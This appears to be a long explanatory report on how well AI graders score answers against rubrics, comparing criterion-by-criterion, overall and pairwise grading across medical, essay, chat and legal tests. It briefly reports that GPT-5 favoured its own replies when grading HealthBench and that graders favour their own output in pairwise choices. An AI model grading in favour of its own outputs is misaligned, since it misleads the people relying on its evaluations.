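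Average scores were also similar across graders in *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built on Chinese online consultations. Three AI graders judged one model's replies to 200 cases, and their mean scores differed by less than 3%. The graders agreed with doctors about as well as with each other, but doctors were more willing to give credit for criteria that describe a strength.

One grader can also be consistently stricter than another. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the test's own grader did for each of 11 models. Stricter grading like this lowers every model's score, but it needn't change their ranking much.

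### Harder cases, one criterion at a time

The 85% to 90% agreement rate includes many easy criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on criteria that AI judges had already disagreed on. These criteria concern whether a reply followed its instructions, such as by keeping to a format or playing a role, and aren't medical.

Four models first judged each reply against its whole list of criteria. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, then had the models judge the rest again and explain their verdicts. The 2,034 criteria on which the models now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then read the explanations for the criteria still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set.

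The table gives each grader's balanced accuracy on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on the "met" criteria and its accuracy on the "not met" criteria, so guessing gets 50%.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

GPT-4o reached 84.4% on the easy set, and even that set leaves out every case on which the four models agreed from the start, so these figures don't mean that it is close to guessing in ordinary use. The order at the top is also uncertain, partly because the first-place model, o3, helped decide the right answers. Two people who checked 160 of the labels also agreed with only 85% of them, so a grader could lose points for being right. Still, the gap between GPT-4.1 and the best graders is too wide to dismiss,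 and it suggests that some of HealthBench's verdicts would change with a stronger grader.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a grader should judge criteria separately or all at once, a question that the research in the first section left open. These are GPT-4.1's results on a mix of easy and hard criteria:

| Request | Verdict only | Explanation, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once | 63.4% | 70.4% |
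| One criterion at a time | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Separate requests did about 12 points better, and explanations added about 7 more. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, showed the same pattern. The test somewhat favors separate requests because it uses only criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging whole lists. A random sample of criteria would probably show a smaller advantage.

The method also affected how much graders differed from each other. Three graders scored the same replies by one small model. When they judged whole lists of criteria without explanations, the share they marked as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged each criterion in a separate request and explained their judgments, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%. The remaining 12-point gap can still be larger than the difference between two competing models.

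Closer agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human verdicts increased AI graders' agreement with each other but not with people.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

A grader should read the answer before deciding whether it meets a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well a grader's verdicts can be predicted without the answer. Four small models answered HealthBench questions, and a grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged the answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

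On criteria it had not seen in training, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Criteria that the grader marked as not met tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

This isn't necessarily a fault in the grader, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording shows it. A small model will seldom give the correct dose of a rare drug, so anyone who reads only the criterion about that dose can guess "not met" and usually be right.

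Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For 493 questions, another model wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader should have returned "met" for the first and "not met" for the second. It did so for 37.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from choosing each verdict at random with equal probability. It gave both answers the same verdict for 44% of the pairs and reversed the verdicts for 18%.

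They also kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In nearly all the failures, the grader returned "not met" both times, and some of these verdicts may have been correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention aspirin meets neither "advises taking aspirin" nor "advises against taking aspirin".

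The results are alarming for this grader, but Qwen 2.5 7B is a weak one. Pan and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy at 65% on their easy set, about 20 points below GPT-4o. Mistral 7B, which wrote the paired answers, was also small and may not always have produced what the researchers asked for, although they inspected the pairs. A grader like this one needs to be checked against doctors before anyone uses it to score medical answers. We don't know whether GPT-4.1 or a newer model would do the same, but the paired-answer test would be easy to repeat with them.

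### Ranking models and judging one answer

The score for a single reply is unreliable even when doctors grade it. In *JHealthBench-L*, two doctors judged the same 78 cases, and their scores differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is a perfect score. The previous section's reply about a possible stroke got 0.32, and a second doctor could easily have given it 0.55.

Choosing the criteria adds to the uncertainty. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric produced a ranking of the same ten AI outputs. The median correlation (Kendall's tau) between two clinicians' rankings was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the experiment, so two rankings typically put roughly 70% to 80% of the pairs of outputs in the same order.

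Random errors partly cancel when a test averages over many conversations. If each score is about 0.3 too high or too low, the average over HealthBench's 5,000 conversations will be off by about 0.3 ÷ √5,000, or 0.004. On a test of 50 conversations, the error would be ten times as large, enough to put two similar models in the wrong order.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. A grader that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their ranking. But if it favors one model, as GPT-5 favored its own replies to HealthBench questions, a larger test will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

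The measured agreement is therefore good enough for ranking models on a large test, as long as the same grader scores every model and graders from other developers rank them in the same order. A lead of two or three points under a single grader is weak evidence that one model is better. Scores from different graders aren't comparable without a correction.

The agreement is not good enough to rely on when deciding whether a particular answer is safe to give a patient. The verdicts on individual criteria are more useful for that than the overall score. If the grader marks emergency advice as "not met", a doctor knows where to look and can check it in a few seconds. A "met" is less reassuring, especially if the criterion is generic or the user left out something important.

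## Does judging by criteria beat one overall judgment?

An AI grader can check an answer against separate criteria, give the whole answer one mark, or pick the better of two answers. It may agree with doctors on single criteria about as well as another doctor would, but that doesn't make criteria the best of the three methods. Researchers have compared the methods on essays, health advice, general chat and legal work, with conflicting results.

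### Why several verdicts might beat one

To give an overall mark, a grader has to find a text's strengths and faults, decide how much each one matters, and turn all this into a number, all in one step. With a yes/no criterion, it only has to answer one small question. Even a fairly weak model can check whether a reply about paracetamol gives the daily limit, and the rubric's author has already decided how many points that earns.

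The other argument is statistical. Random errors partly cancel across the criteria of a rubric, as they do across the conversations in a large test. The more independent the errors are, the more they cancel.

Suppose a rubric has m criteria of equal weight, and the error in each verdict has a standard deviation of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two verdicts. The variance of the summed errors is m terms of σ², one for each verdict, plus m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of verdicts. Dividing the sum by m to get the mean divides the variance by m²:

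variance of the mean = (mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) ÷ m² = σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m

With 10 criteria and σ = 1, independent errors give a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 5.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.74. The table gives the standard deviation for other cases:

| Criteria | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
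| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If the errors in the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones, and adding another ninety hardly helps. If each verdict has an error of 1, a single overall mark with an error of 0.7 would be more accurate than the average of all hundred.

The formula covers only random errors. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the verdicts share.

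### Why the errors tend to go together

One reason is the halo effect: a grader that likes an essay's style may also give it too much credit for organization. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on this effect in human raters from as early as 1920, and recent work on related effects in AI graders. Graders can also confuse criteria that sound alike. If a grader treats "well organized" and "easy to follow" as the same question, the rubric counts one judgment twice, along with any error in it.

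Grading each criterion in a separate request is supposed to limit both problems. If it does, graders should be less accurate when they see the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods using three inexpensive graders from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of texts with human judgments, including HealthBench replies. Graders were more accurate with the whole rubric in 13 of the 27 comparisons, less accurate in 11, and equally accurate in three. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons, and both favored the whole rubric. Both were on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, where accuracy rose by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini.

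This seems to contradict the 12-point advantage for separate requests that Pan and colleagues found, but they tested an older model on unusually contested criteria. On more ordinary criteria, newer graders may do about as well either way. Separate requests also can't remove every halo effect, because each one contains the whole text, so an essay's fluency can sway the grader in all six.

Luna's results on ELLIPSE look a little like blurring. When Luna was given the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, so the two ended up nearly equal. This could happen if Luna began to give more similar marks to different traits, but Luna also became less harsh overall, so the results don't prove it.

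That harshness is a clearer example of errors that don't cancel. With separate requests, Luna's marks on ELLIPSE averaged 1.28 levels lower than the human raters' marks.

Using several graders may not help much either, since they often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other graders gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven sets of texts marked mainly on scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with human raters. On the ELLIPSE essays, average agreement (QWK) was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and human raters.

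### Essays: trait marks, checklists and overall marks

*Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for marking essays by criterion. A language model first divides writing ability into traits and writes scoring criteria for each. It then marks the essay on one trait in each round of a conversation. The software averages the marks and rescales the averages to fit the scoring range. The method doesn't need essays that people have already marked.

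Hong and colleagues used this method as a point of comparison for RULERS. They also tested a checklist method, in which the grader answers simple questions drawn from the criteria, and a single overall mark based on the original rubric. These are the QWKs with human marks on two essay collections:

| Essays | Grader | Overall mark | Trait by trait | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | GPT-4o mini | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.463 |
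| ASAP 2.0 | GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.447 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.317 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.380 |
| DREsS | GPT-4o mini | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.105 |
| DREsS | GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.206 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.249 | 0.202 | 0.224 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.297 | 0.371 | 0.114 |

Marking trait by trait beat the overall mark in seven of the eight cases. The checklist beat the overall mark in only three, all on ASAP 2.0, and did worse than it with every model on DREsS, possibly because the human total in DREsS is the sum of three marks on scales. Marking by trait follows the same procedure as the instructors, while a checklist records whether something is present, which may be a poor measure of how well the student did it.

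Trait marks don't always help, though. Hong and colleagues also tested summaries that people had given an overall score. On these summaries, the trait method did worse than overall marking with three of the four models, and GPT-4o mini's QWK fell from 0.328 to 0.089.

To see how much of RULERS's lead came from its 200 human-marked essays, Hong and colleagues gave the other methods the same kind of correction, with GPT-4o mini as the grader:

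| Method | ASAP 2.0, before | ASAP 2.0, after | DREsS, before | DREsS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.240 | 0.345 |
| Checklist | 0.463 | 0.546 | 0.105 | 0.328 |
| RULERS | – | 0.708 | – | 0.529 |

The correction closed about a third of the gap between the overall mark and RULERS. But RULERS still had an advantage, because the software received its separate trait scores and could learn how much each one mattered to the human markers, while it received only a final score from the other methods. So some of the remaining lead may come from better weights rather than better judgments. That would still favor using criteria, since an overall mark has no separate scores to reweight.

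MAGIC's gains from using a separate grader for each criterion also favor marking by trait.

A longer rubric doesn't always make scoring more accurate. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score essays from the TOEFL English test with a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the four scored about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and the shorter prompts cost less. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric became more detailed, much as GPT-4o did on the DREsS essays. A grader can still mark each trait separately with a short rubric.

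### Health answers: general and specific criteria

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four ways of judging replies to HealthBench questions. Graders from the Qwen family either gave each reply a single score without a rubric or used one of three sets of criteria: 5 general criteria such as accuracy, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the criteria doctors had written for that question. When using criteria, the grader judged the reply on each one separately and added up the points. For each question, the grader scored a good reply and a bad one, and got the pair right if the good one scored higher.

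The question-specific criteria gave the most accurate results. The 37 shared criteria were also more accurate than the single score, but they often produced ties because the graders marked them as met for both replies.

However, the test was fairly easy for specific criteria. Doctors wrote the good replies, and a language model wrote the bad ones, with instructions to follow criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. A reply about a headache might therefore try to meet criteria about storing vaccines, and it would fail almost any criterion about headaches. Choosing between two sensible replies, one of which has the wrong dose, is harder and closer to what a developer or hospital needs. A grader could also have reacted to differences in writing style between the doctors and the model, as well as to the content.

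Dhole's result still fits what Wu and colleagues found on writing tasks, where judging by task-specific criteria matched human choices much more often than judging by general ones. Using five separate criteria does little good if two very different answers meet all five.

### General chat: graders that agree on a ranking

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring by criteria makes a ranking of models depend less on the choice of grader. Three graders from different companies scored replies by 16 models to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 had written the yes/no criteria, about 13 per conversation.

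For the overall judgment, the grader gave each reply a mark from 1 to 10, using the same criteria as guidance. The comparison is unusually clean because the grader had the same information under both methods, which differed mainly in whether it had to give a verdict on each criterion.

| Method | Models with the same rank under the two graders that differed most | Average gap between neighboring models, out of 100 |
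|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 7 of 16 | 2.24 |
| Yes/no criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 |
| Yes/no criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 3.26 |

With overall marks, the Gemini grader ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two graders ranked GPT-5.2 first. These differences largely disappeared when the graders used yes/no criteria. The rankings were already close with overall marks, with an average rank correlation of 0.986 between graders, but a difference of one rank matters to a developer who wants to know which model is best.

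The filtering is less convincing. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed about 35% of the criteria, including those that all 16 models passed or all 16 failed, those that the best two models failed and the worst one passed, and those on which one grader's verdict changed when it repeated the test. They used the same models and graders to choose the criteria and to measure agreement afterwards, so the perfect result is partly a product of the selection. Applying the filtered criteria to new models would show whether the agreement holds.

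A criterion that every model passes adds the same amount to every score and makes the differences between models look smaller, so removing it widens the gaps. Filtering widened the gaps by 47%, compared with the 54% expected if the models had done equally well on all the criteria removed.

A bigger problem is that the test had no human judgments to compare with, so the graders' agreement could come partly from shared errors. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing replies by three models, including one of its own replies, and then came first in the ranking. It may have deserved first place, but if the criteria favored its way of answering, every grader would have repeated that bias, and their agreement would make the result look more objective than it was. Malaquias Junior and colleagues list a comparison with human judgment as future work.

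### Legal work: comparing two answers

The result least favorable to rubrics comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*. They had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a clause in a warrant agreement.

Yang and colleagues built the differences in quality into the answers, because any human judgment of quality would have favored one of the methods being tested. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three answers to each task, at excellent, good and intermediate levels. The prompt specified how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance each answer should have. For about half of the tasks, each lawyer scored the three answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written for the task. For the rest, the lawyer compared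 the answers two at a time.

| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of single judgments that favored the better level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first two rows show gaps of very different sizes. The second row counts single judgments, with ties on the rubric counted as half. For the first row, Yang and colleagues combined all the judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair, before ranking the three levels. If these judgments were independent and each was right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. The lawyers' rubric scores were averaged rather than counted as votes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how combining judgments can turn a 13-point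 lead into a much larger one.

The rubrics did poorly mainly because they didn't distinguish between answers of different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared such answers criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer got more points more often than not. The scores weren't all near the maximum, and leaving out the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

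All eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, favoring the better level more often with pairwise comparison than with the rubric. For GPT-5.4, however, penalties were part of the problem. It gave better answers more points for their strengths, but its deductions for faults hid the difference. Its rubric results improved substantially without the penalties.

### How far the legal result goes

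Better answers in the test also tended to be longer, and people may prefer a longer answer because it looks more thorough. To check this, Yang and colleagues had lawyers return to judge 300 pairs in which the length order was reversed, so the lower-quality answer was usually the longer one. They estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better level was associated with length. If that share holds for all the pairs, the 66.9% would fall to about 56% without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54.2%. This comparison isn't quite fair, since length may have helped the rubric scores too. Not all of the length effect is bias, because covering more exceptions can make a legal answer better.

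*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, raises two more objections. The prompt changed every dimension of quality at once, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are designed to capture that. And no one had checked these rubrics against answers with known grades. But *SoK* also cites a study in which pairwise ranking beat absolute scoring for essays, so the result may not be limited to law.

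The time advantage depends on the number of answers. With three answers there are three pairs, so both methods take three judgments. With ten answers there are 45 pairs. At the same speeds, judging every pair would take 86 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. A tester could save time by comparing only some of the pairs, but would then have fewer judgments to help correct mistakes.

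In JudgmentBench, lawyers also either scored one answer at a time against separate criteria or compared two answers without them. A lawyer who gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10 might have done no better than with the rubric. So the results favor comparing answers over scoring them, but they can't show that one overall mark is better than a rubric.

### A rubric in the prompt, but only one verdict

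A grader can also use a rubric while comparing two answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this with three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They attached a short rubric for each type of question, and the model then made a single choice. They compared this with seven solved examples in the prompt and with reasoning before the choice. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters:

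| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0 |
| Reasoning before the choice | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

For this model, the rubric raised the average of the four scores by 4.9 points, slightly more than the seven examples did and at about a sixth of the cost. Reasoning raised the average more, by 10.5 points.

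Safety was the exception, with the rubric beating reasoning by almost eight points, probably because it explained when a model should refuse a request and when refusing would be a mistake. Someone has to decide that policy, and a model can't work it out by reasoning longer. The rubric also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model on safety, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion, got slightly worse. It may have been too weak to apply the rubric.

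These results concern the content of a rubric, since the models didn't give a separate verdict on each criterion. They also don't show whether a model that already reasons before it chooses would benefit from a rubric. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 judged criteria more accurately when it wrote an explanation before each verdict, so rubrics and reasoning may work well together.

Separate verdicts can cost more, but how much more depends on how the grader gives them. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report savings of up to 4.8 times from putting all the questions in one request instead of sending one request per question. Rao and Callison-Burch's graders needed 4.9 times as many requests when they judged criteria separately, but the cost rose only 1.2 to 1.8 times. Most of the cost came from the text the graders wrote, and they reasoned about and explained each verdict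 whether they judged the criteria together or separately.

### Is quality more than a sum of criteria?

These tests all rest on the assumption that a good enough list of criteria could capture what makes a text good. The education researcher Royce Sadler questioned this in 2009, and Yang and colleagues cite his work among the reasons to consider comparison instead. A rubric directs attention to qualities its author thought of in advance, but experienced judges may recognize others that they have trouble putting into words.

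Suppose one essay on school uniforms states its position, gives three familiar reasons, answers an objection and ends with a summary. Another gives only one reason, which is that the writer's family one month had to choose between buying a blazer and paying the electricity bill. Readers remember the second essay, but a typical rubric would give the first more points.

The parts of a text also affect each other. Raising an objection strengthens an essay if the writer answers it well and weakens it otherwise. A personal story can support one argument but distract from another. A grader could score every criterion correctly and still rank essays in the wrong order, because adding up the points ignores how the parts work together.

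One reply is that the author can improve the list. After reading the second essay, a teacher might add a criterion for evidence that makes the cost of uniforms vivid. This works for any quality that somebody can describe, even if only after reading the essay. It works less well when the criteria are fixed and students see them before they write.

JudgmentBench is weaker evidence for Sadler's view than it first appears. The prompt briefly described each of the six qualities that separated the answers, so they can be put into words. A rubric with criteria for analytical depth and nuance might have done much better than the ones supplied. Anyone can test this, since Yang and colleagues have released the answers. The advantage of pairwise comparison was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have benefited most if it came mainly from expertise that is hard to put into words.

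Another reply is to keep an overall judgment as the final step, which worked better in MAGIC than averaging the separate marks. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform a comparison rather than to produce a score. *SoK* mentions one test of this kind, on US exams, in which a pairwise grader given the rubric did as well as rubric scoring. It notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons that use anchors and give a reason for each criterion.

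A grader that can reward unlisted strengths can also reward length, or a style it favors. Pombal and colleagues found that graders favored their own output more when they chose between two texts than when they judged yes/no criteria. Students also have little chance of disputing marks they lost for a reason nobody wrote down.

I think the objection is strongest when a grader has to choose the best of several good essays. It is much weaker when an answer has to include something essential. For example, a reply about a possible stroke is bad if it doesn't say to call an ambulance, even if the rest of its advice is wise.

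### When criteria are worth using

Criteria help most when they describe ways the texts differ. The question-specific criteria in Dhole's test described such differences, but about three quarters of the criterion comparisons in JudgmentBench ended in ties. Before using a rubric, a tester can try it on a few pairs of answers that experts agree are of different quality. If both answers get the same verdict on most criteria, more careful grading won't help much.

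The grader's verdict should also take the same form as the standard it is compared with. For DREsS, where instructors gave marks on scales, trait marks usually did better than an overall mark, and a plain checklist did worse. A checklist can still be useful there if its scores are corrected using human marks, as in RULERS. Without human marks, a marker cannot tell whether the grader is too harsh or gives one trait too much weight.

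Pairwise comparison is better for choosing between two answers than for deciding whether either is good enough. If two replies about a possible stroke both recommend aspirin before a scan, a grader comparing them will still pick one, but a grader applying a criterion about aspirin will mark both as dangerous. A list of unmet criteria is also more useful than a preference to a writer who wants to revise.

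A developer who only needs to know which of two models writes better legal memos may do better to compare the memos directly, as long as the test controls for length. For a health chatbot, a single omission can matter more than the general quality of the reply, so a separate verdict on each criterion is safer, even if those verdicts rank the replies less well.

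## How should criteria be written and added up?

A rubric's author must decide whether to use the same criteria for every text, how to word each criterion, and how many points it is worth. The grader only applies the rubric, so even a strong grader can misjudge a text if the rubric is poor.

### Can one fixed list cover everything?

Criteria written for a single task have usually matched human choices better than general ones. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write new criteria for each question before it scores the answers. The paper also gives a mathematical argument against fixed lists. For any finite list of criteria, combined with any weights, some standard of quality has zero correlation with the total score. A person trying to predict that kind of quality from the score would do no better than guessing the average every time.

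Suppose a rubric for letters has two criteria, a formal greeting worth 3 points and a formal sign-off worth 2. The reader, however, only cares whether the two match:

| Greeting | Sign-off | Score | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | 5 | good |
| Formal | Informal | 3 | bad |
| Informal | Formal | 2 | bad |
| Informal | Informal | 0 | good |

If all four kinds of letter are equally common, the good and bad letters both average 2.5 points. Changing the weights doesn't help, because both groups always average half the available points.

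Adding a third criterion, "the greeting and sign-off match", would solve the problem. The theorem would then guarantee only that someone could invent another standard that all three criteria miss. The proof starts with a list of criteria and then picks a standard, whereas a teacher or doctor with a well-defined task starts with a standard and writes criteria to fit it. The theorem therefore implies very little about whether their list is any good.

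The theorem also covers only weighted sums. A rule that gave a point for "both formal or neither" would work with the original two criteria. The theorem doesn't favor CARMO over fixed lists either, since CARMO also gives each text a number, and somebody could define a standard unrelated to that number too. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their use in practice. The experiments are a better reason to write criteria for each task.

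### Who should write them?

If every question needs its own criteria, it is tempting to let a model write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators wrote yes/no criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. AI graders then chose between the answers with no rubric, with criteria a model had written, or with the human criteria. These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the seven graders, and the average for all seven:

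| Grader | No rubric | Model-written criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Average of all seven | 50.4 | 56.2 | 82.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the last two columns as 27%, but the gap is in percentage points, and its average over the seven graders is closer to 26. The relative gain would be 47%.

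The pairs were deliberately hard. In many, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or had a more confident tone. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human criteria called for an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that simply assumed 3% beat one that asked. The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with model-written criteria and 91.3% with human ones, which spelled out when to refuse. (Only about 80 of the pairs concerned safety.)

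Generating more criteria with a model didn't make Gemini 3 Flash more accurate. Its accuracy stayed near 57% however many rubrics the model produced, compared with 75.4% when it used two human criteria picked at random from each list. The length of a list is also a poor guide to its quality. In *Rubricon* (2026), the experts' rubrics for HealthBench questions averaged 14.7 criteria, while the averages for six automated methods ranged from 7.9 to 24.1.

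Whether humans wrote the criteria may not matter most, though. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes criteria that software learned by trying to separate answers that are hard to tell apart. On RubricBench, these criteria came within 0.3 points of the human-written ones overall but trailed on safety, at 83.8% to 92.5%. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which concerns long answers to research questions, human-written rubrics came last, winning 28% of their matches against other rubrics. Rubrics from a model's general knowledge won 40%, and rubrics from the paper's own method won 70%.

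To write good criteria, a model may only need better information about what separates good answers from bad ones. Dhole found that Qwen3-14B wrote criteria for HealthBench questions that matched the doctors' criteria poorly. When the prompt included doctors' criteria for 20 similar questions, the model's criteria matched the doctors' more closely and were better at separating good replies from bad ones. A hospital could have doctors write criteria for a few hundred typical questions, then use a model to adapt them to new questions, with a doctor reviewing the adapted criteria wherever safety is at stake.

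### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Sample answers are another source of information. Shen and colleagues use them in Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method for improving a model's first draft of a rubric:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes criteria, about seven on average.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Gives safe advice about the dose" might become "gives the interval between doses" and "gives the daily limit".
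3. The software drops any criterion that favors an answer by a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over one by a stronger model (GPT-4o), since such a criterion probably points the wrong way.
4. The model removes criteria that largely repeat others.
5. The cycle starts again, and it stops once the software has rejected 15 proposals. By then there are about 20 criteria.
6. The software sets the weights so that criteria that tend to rise and fall together don't count too heavily.

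The last step needs only a record of how the verdicts vary together, not human labels. Suppose three criteria are equally useful, but the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent. Equal weights would largely count the same thing twice, so RRD gives the first two a weight of about 0.75 each and the third a weight of 1.

The theory behind this step sets an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong answer. The limit falls as the following ratio rises:

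ratio = (average lead of the better answer)² ÷ variance of the errors in that lead

If each criterion contributes a lead of 1 with an error variance of 1, equal weights give 3² ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.96, and the adjusted weights give slightly more, 2.07.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions, and on PPE, a collection of 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

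| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the question alone made both graders worse than having no rubric. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, showing the model sample answers raised accuracy by 23.9 points, splitting and filtering the criteria added 3.2 more, and weighting them added another 3.3. But sample answers alone beat having no rubric in only one of the four columns, while RRD did so in all four.

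The third step is the most doubtful, because the stronger model usually gives the better answer but isn't always better on every point. If GPT-4o tends to sound too certain and the weaker model doesn't, the software could reject a good criterion about admitting uncertainty. A developer could check for this by having an expert read the rejected criteria.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

The most detailed list of faults to look for is RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives nine kinds. The examples here are for the question about paracetamol from the first section:

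| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Gives good advice" |
| No basis for checking | "States the correct daily limit", without saying what it is |
| Several requirements in one | "Gives the interval and the daily limit and suggests rest" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the daily limit |
| Wrong target | "Explains how paracetamol was discovered" |
| Too rigid | "Uses the exact words 'four hours'" |
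| Redundant | "Gives the interval" and "says how long to wait between doses" |
| Easy to game | "Mentions at least five safety facts" |
| Wrong weights | 10 points for a friendly tone and 2 for the daily limit |

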